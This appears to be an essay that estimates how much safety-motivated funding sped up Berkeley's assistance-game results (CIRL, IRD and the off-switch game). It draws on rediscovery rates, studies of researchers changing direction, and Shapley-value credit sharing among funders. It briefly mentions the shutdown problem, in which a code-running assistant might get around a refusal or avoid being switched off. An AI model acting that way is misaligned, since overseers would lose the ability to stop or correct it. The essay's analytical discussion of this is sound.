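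Most of the knowledge and tools for the Berkeley results existed by the early 2010s, but hardly anyone outside AI safety was paying attention to shutdown.

Merton also warned that the "inevitability" holds only under conditions nobody had properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others tried and failed. He thought that a scientific genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries separately. If something similar is true of a productive research group, the three Berkeley results would have come from different people at different times without the group, which is a reason to estimate their delays separately.

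Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to measure how often researchers independently reach the same result, which lists of famous coincidences can't show. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If projects were on average half finished, the 1.2% implies a risk of being beaten of about 2.5% per project. A study of structural biology from 1999 to 2017 found that 2.9% of proteins involved more than one independent team. For US patents, the figure was about 0.02%.

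Clancy then asks what would happen if the original discoverer dropped the idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years. In the speed-up model, a 2.5% annual chance means an average delay of 40 years, much longer than any in the table above.

The table therefore assumes that the Berkeley results were much more likely than an average paper to have a second discoverer. Some evidence supports this. Ideas that look important in advance attract more people, and in the structural biology data the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that a 10% annual chance of rediscovery might be realistic for important papers, which would leave a 12% probability of no rediscovery in 20 years. The ten-year delay for CIRL is based on this rate.

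These rates apply only loosely to AI theory. It is fairly clear when two laboratories have solved the same protein structure, but whether two models of assistance are equivalent depends on how strict the standard is. The chance of rediscovery may also change from year to year as related knowledge grows.

Clancy thinks the most fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but didn't look important beforehand. The off-switch result is a borderline case, because it looked important to safety researchers but not to most roboticists. With a safety community, it could have had a 50% chance of being rediscovered each year, and without one, a chance close to zero. Cold War mathematics is a partial precedent. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and found nobody in America who could help, although Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems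 of that kind.

### What it costs to change a researcher's direction

Rediscovery also depends on whether people in one field will move to a question in another. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied calls for proposals at the US National Institutes of Health, each offering about $2 million to $3 million for work on a narrow topic. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

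He then estimated how much money it would take for a scientist to change direction, using the money on offer, how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic, and whether the scientist applied. A scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a 30% change. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of a fairly small change at an extra $1 million a year. Similarity mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

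At either price, the 2016 grant would have paid for about one scientist to make a modest change of direction, and it had to support a centre with eight professors. This fits the history, since Russell had changed direction two years earlier, without waiting for a centre, and Dragan already worked on robots that infer what people want, so she had little to change. The grant probably did more to help people continue working on the subject than to attract them to it.

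Myers's prices may be too high for this kind of research. Biomedical laboratories have specialised staff and equipment that a theorist doesn't need to start on a new problem. Myers also studied established scientists, whereas Hadfield-Menell changed subject as a second- or third-year student. But other research suggests that switching has drawbacks outside biomedicine too. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) found that papers further from a researcher's earlier work were less likely to be published and had less impact, across fields and funding contexts. Gautheron (2023) found that the effort of learning a new subject affected how physicists redirected their work.

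The difficulty of changing research topics lengthens the delay most for the off-switch result, because a roboticist would have had to take up an unfamiliar question with no obvious use for the answer. It matters less for the teaching game, which required little change from people already building assistants. Subsidising such changes isn't necessarily wasteful, since *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) reports that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than cover the extra cost.

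### When a leading scientist disappears

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Russell had not changed direction in 2014, but economists have studied what happens to a field when it suddenly loses a leader. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared 3,076 of these scientists' small subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose leaders had survived. They defined subfields by topic, using keywords and the words in titles and abstracts, so a subfield could include people who had never worked with its leader.

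After a leader died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output rose by an estimated 5.2%, though this estimate is imprecise. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

This is only limited evidence that Russell was replaceable, because the people who filled the gap didn't write the papers the dead scientist would have written. If the same pattern held in AI, then without Russell there might have been just as much research on what machines should aim for, but no off-switch game.

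The comparison is also loose, because Azoulay and colleagues studied leaders leaving established fields, whereas assistance games barely existed before Russell's group worked on them. They found that outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a living star, but in 2014 assistance games had no star to deter anyone. They also advise against applying their results to fields with a different pattern of collaboration.

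### Whether robotics would have got there

If discoveries follow once knowledge, tools and attention are in place, then by 2015 robotics had nearly everything it needed to produce CIRL and a practical version of IRD. One laboratory at Carnegie Mellon already had both halves of CIRL's teaching game, and engineers regularly saw badly written reward functions fail.

But most of these ingredients had been available for years. Fern's group and the Carnegie Mellon researchers both noticed the next step without taking it, although CIRL was already public when the Carnegie Mellon extension appeared in 2017, so the Carnegie Mellon researchers would have received less credit for taking it. Engineers would also have been satisfied with a robot that becomes cautious in unfamiliar places, and they had no need to work out what can be inferred about a person from the reward function they wrote. The overlap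 therefore suggests that without the safety motivation this work would have been delayed by some years, rather than not delayed, and the argument doesn't apply to the work on shutdown.

The argument that safety motivation made a counterfactual difference is most convincing for the work on shutdown. Roboticists did not yet have the problem that the off-switch game addresses. Moving to an unfamiliar question takes a lot of effort, and most ideas are not about to be discovered by someone else. The proof is short, but someone had to ask the question before they could find it.

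That could have changed as machines changed. The assistant in Garber and colleagues' 2024 paper runs code on a person's computer, and engineers building such a system have a practical reason to ask when it should wait for permission and whether it could get around a refusal. A robotics or software company might therefore have found the off-switch result without any concern about catastrophe. This makes a delay of 20 years or more unlikely and points to the lower half of the 5–20 range. But the result would have arrived only after people had built machines that needed it. For safety, such a delay could do much more harm than an equally long delay in improving kitchen robots.

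### Credit that adds up to more than the total

The Berkeley papers depended on both the safety motive and robotics skill, though the two arguments treat them as competing explanations. Suppose the safety motive alone would have produced work worth 2 units, perhaps an essay on why machines should defer to people, while robotics skill alone would have produced a better assistant, worth 3 units. Suppose also that the two together produced papers worth 10 units.

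Suppose the papers were worth 10 units. Without the safety motive, the world would have had 3, so the motive's counterfactual impact is 7. Without robotics skill, the world would have had 2, so the skill's impact is 8. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 15, so if safety donors claim 7 and robotics funders claim 8, they count 5 units twice.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, avoids this. It imagines the contributors joining in every possible order, notes how much each one adds on joining, and takes the average. The safety motive adds 2 if it comes first and 7 if it comes after robotics skill:

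$$\text{safety motive} = \frac{2 + 7}{2} = 4.5 \qquad \text{robotics skill} = \frac{3 + 8}{2} = 5.5$$

The two shares now add up to 10. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommends the method to donors for this reason and because it gives equal credit to interchangeable contributors.

Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. Sempere uses the example of Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus. Either would have done so without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. The off-switch game has a similar structure. Suppose that other safety researchers would have found the result 1.5 years later than Russell's group, and that without either group it would have come 10 years late. Russell's group then has a counterfactual impact of 1.5 years, and the others have none, because the Berkeley paper would have appeared on time without them. Together,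 though, the two groups account for 10 years. The Shapley value gives 5.75 of those years to Russell's group and 4.25 to the others.

These shares depend on who counts as a contributor. Suppose that in the 10-unit example, robotics skill comes from two people and is useless unless both take part. The safety motive still adds 2 if it arrives first. It also adds 2 if it arrives second, because one roboticist can do nothing alone, and 7 if it arrives last. Its share falls from 4.5 to $(2+2+7)/3$, or 3.67, although nothing about the research has changed. At Berkeley one could count the safety motive and robotics skill, the five authors, or all their funders, and each list would give different shares. It is also hard to say what any subset would have produced alone.

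### What to ask before the next grant

Shapley values divide credit for joint work among the people who did it. That might be useful to a historian, or to several funders who want to avoid counting the same credit twice across their annual reports. But a funder deciding on its next grant needs to know what that grant will change.

Suppose the funder can support one of two projects. The first is worth 10 units, and another donor will certainly pay for it. The second is worth 4, and nobody else will pay for it. If either donor could pay for the first project, each would get a Shapley value of 5. A funder that wanted the highest Shapley value would therefore choose the first project and add nothing, whereas paying for the second would add 4.

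This problem arises because the other donor has already decided. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues for using Shapley values among donors who affect one another's choices. It quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's advice to use them when the other agents' decisions are still "live".

Even then, Shapley values can mislead. A commenter on the post imagined three groups, each with a 50% chance of solving a problem worth 8 units, at a cost of 2 per group. The expected net value is 2 if one or two groups try, but only 1 if all three do, because the expected benefit is then 7 and the total cost is 6. Each group's Shapley value is still positive, at one third of a unit, so all three would go ahead if they compared joining only with doing nothing, even though they would do better to talk to one another first.

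The funder also has to consider how its grant changes what other donors fund. Suppose that a grant would pay for research worth 6 units, but there is a 50% chance that another donor would have paid for it and can now fund something else worth 4. The grant then adds 6 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 5. A funder that ignored the other donor would count 6, and one that assumed the other donor's money would achieve nothing elsewhere would count 3.

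Estimates of counterfactual impact often assume that each dollar does about as much good as the one before it. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that assessments of charities rely on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts. A new centre is plausibly one such context, because Russell did not plan to announce one without substantial new money. A tenth of the grant might have produced no centre, while the last tenth might have paid for just one more student. The launch grant's average effect per dollar is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a renewal.

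### If the results made little practical difference

These calculations would be pointless if the three results were worth almost nothing, because even a 20-year delay would then make little difference. There are reasons to think their value was small. Hadfield-Menell himself expected little reduction in existential risk from building current systems as assistance games, "The Off-Switch Game" failed to persuade its intended readers, and chatbot developers adopted learning from human comparisons instead.

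IRD gave engineers a time-saving tool, but robotics would probably have found this sort of benefit soon without the safety motive. Results with immediate uses tend to have a high value per year and a short delay. The off-switch result may have had a long delay because it had no immediate use, so it would be wrong to credit it with both the long delay and the value of a working product.

The papers could still have been valuable by changing what other people worked on, which was the main use Hadfield-Menell saw for assistance games. A formal paper by well-known AI researchers may also have persuaded students that safety was a respectable subject. An equivalent theorem in a paper about household assistants would not have done that, even if published the same year. The relevant delay for this kind of influence is how long someone else would have taken to make safety respectable, which could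 be longer or shorter than the delay for any of the three results.

Nobody has measured how much the papers influenced people to enter the field. If that influence was negligible, the safety motive's share of the credit matters mainly to historians. If the papers brought in even a few capable people years earlier than they would otherwise have come, most of the papers' value lies in what those people did next, and an estimate based on the three theorems would leave it out.
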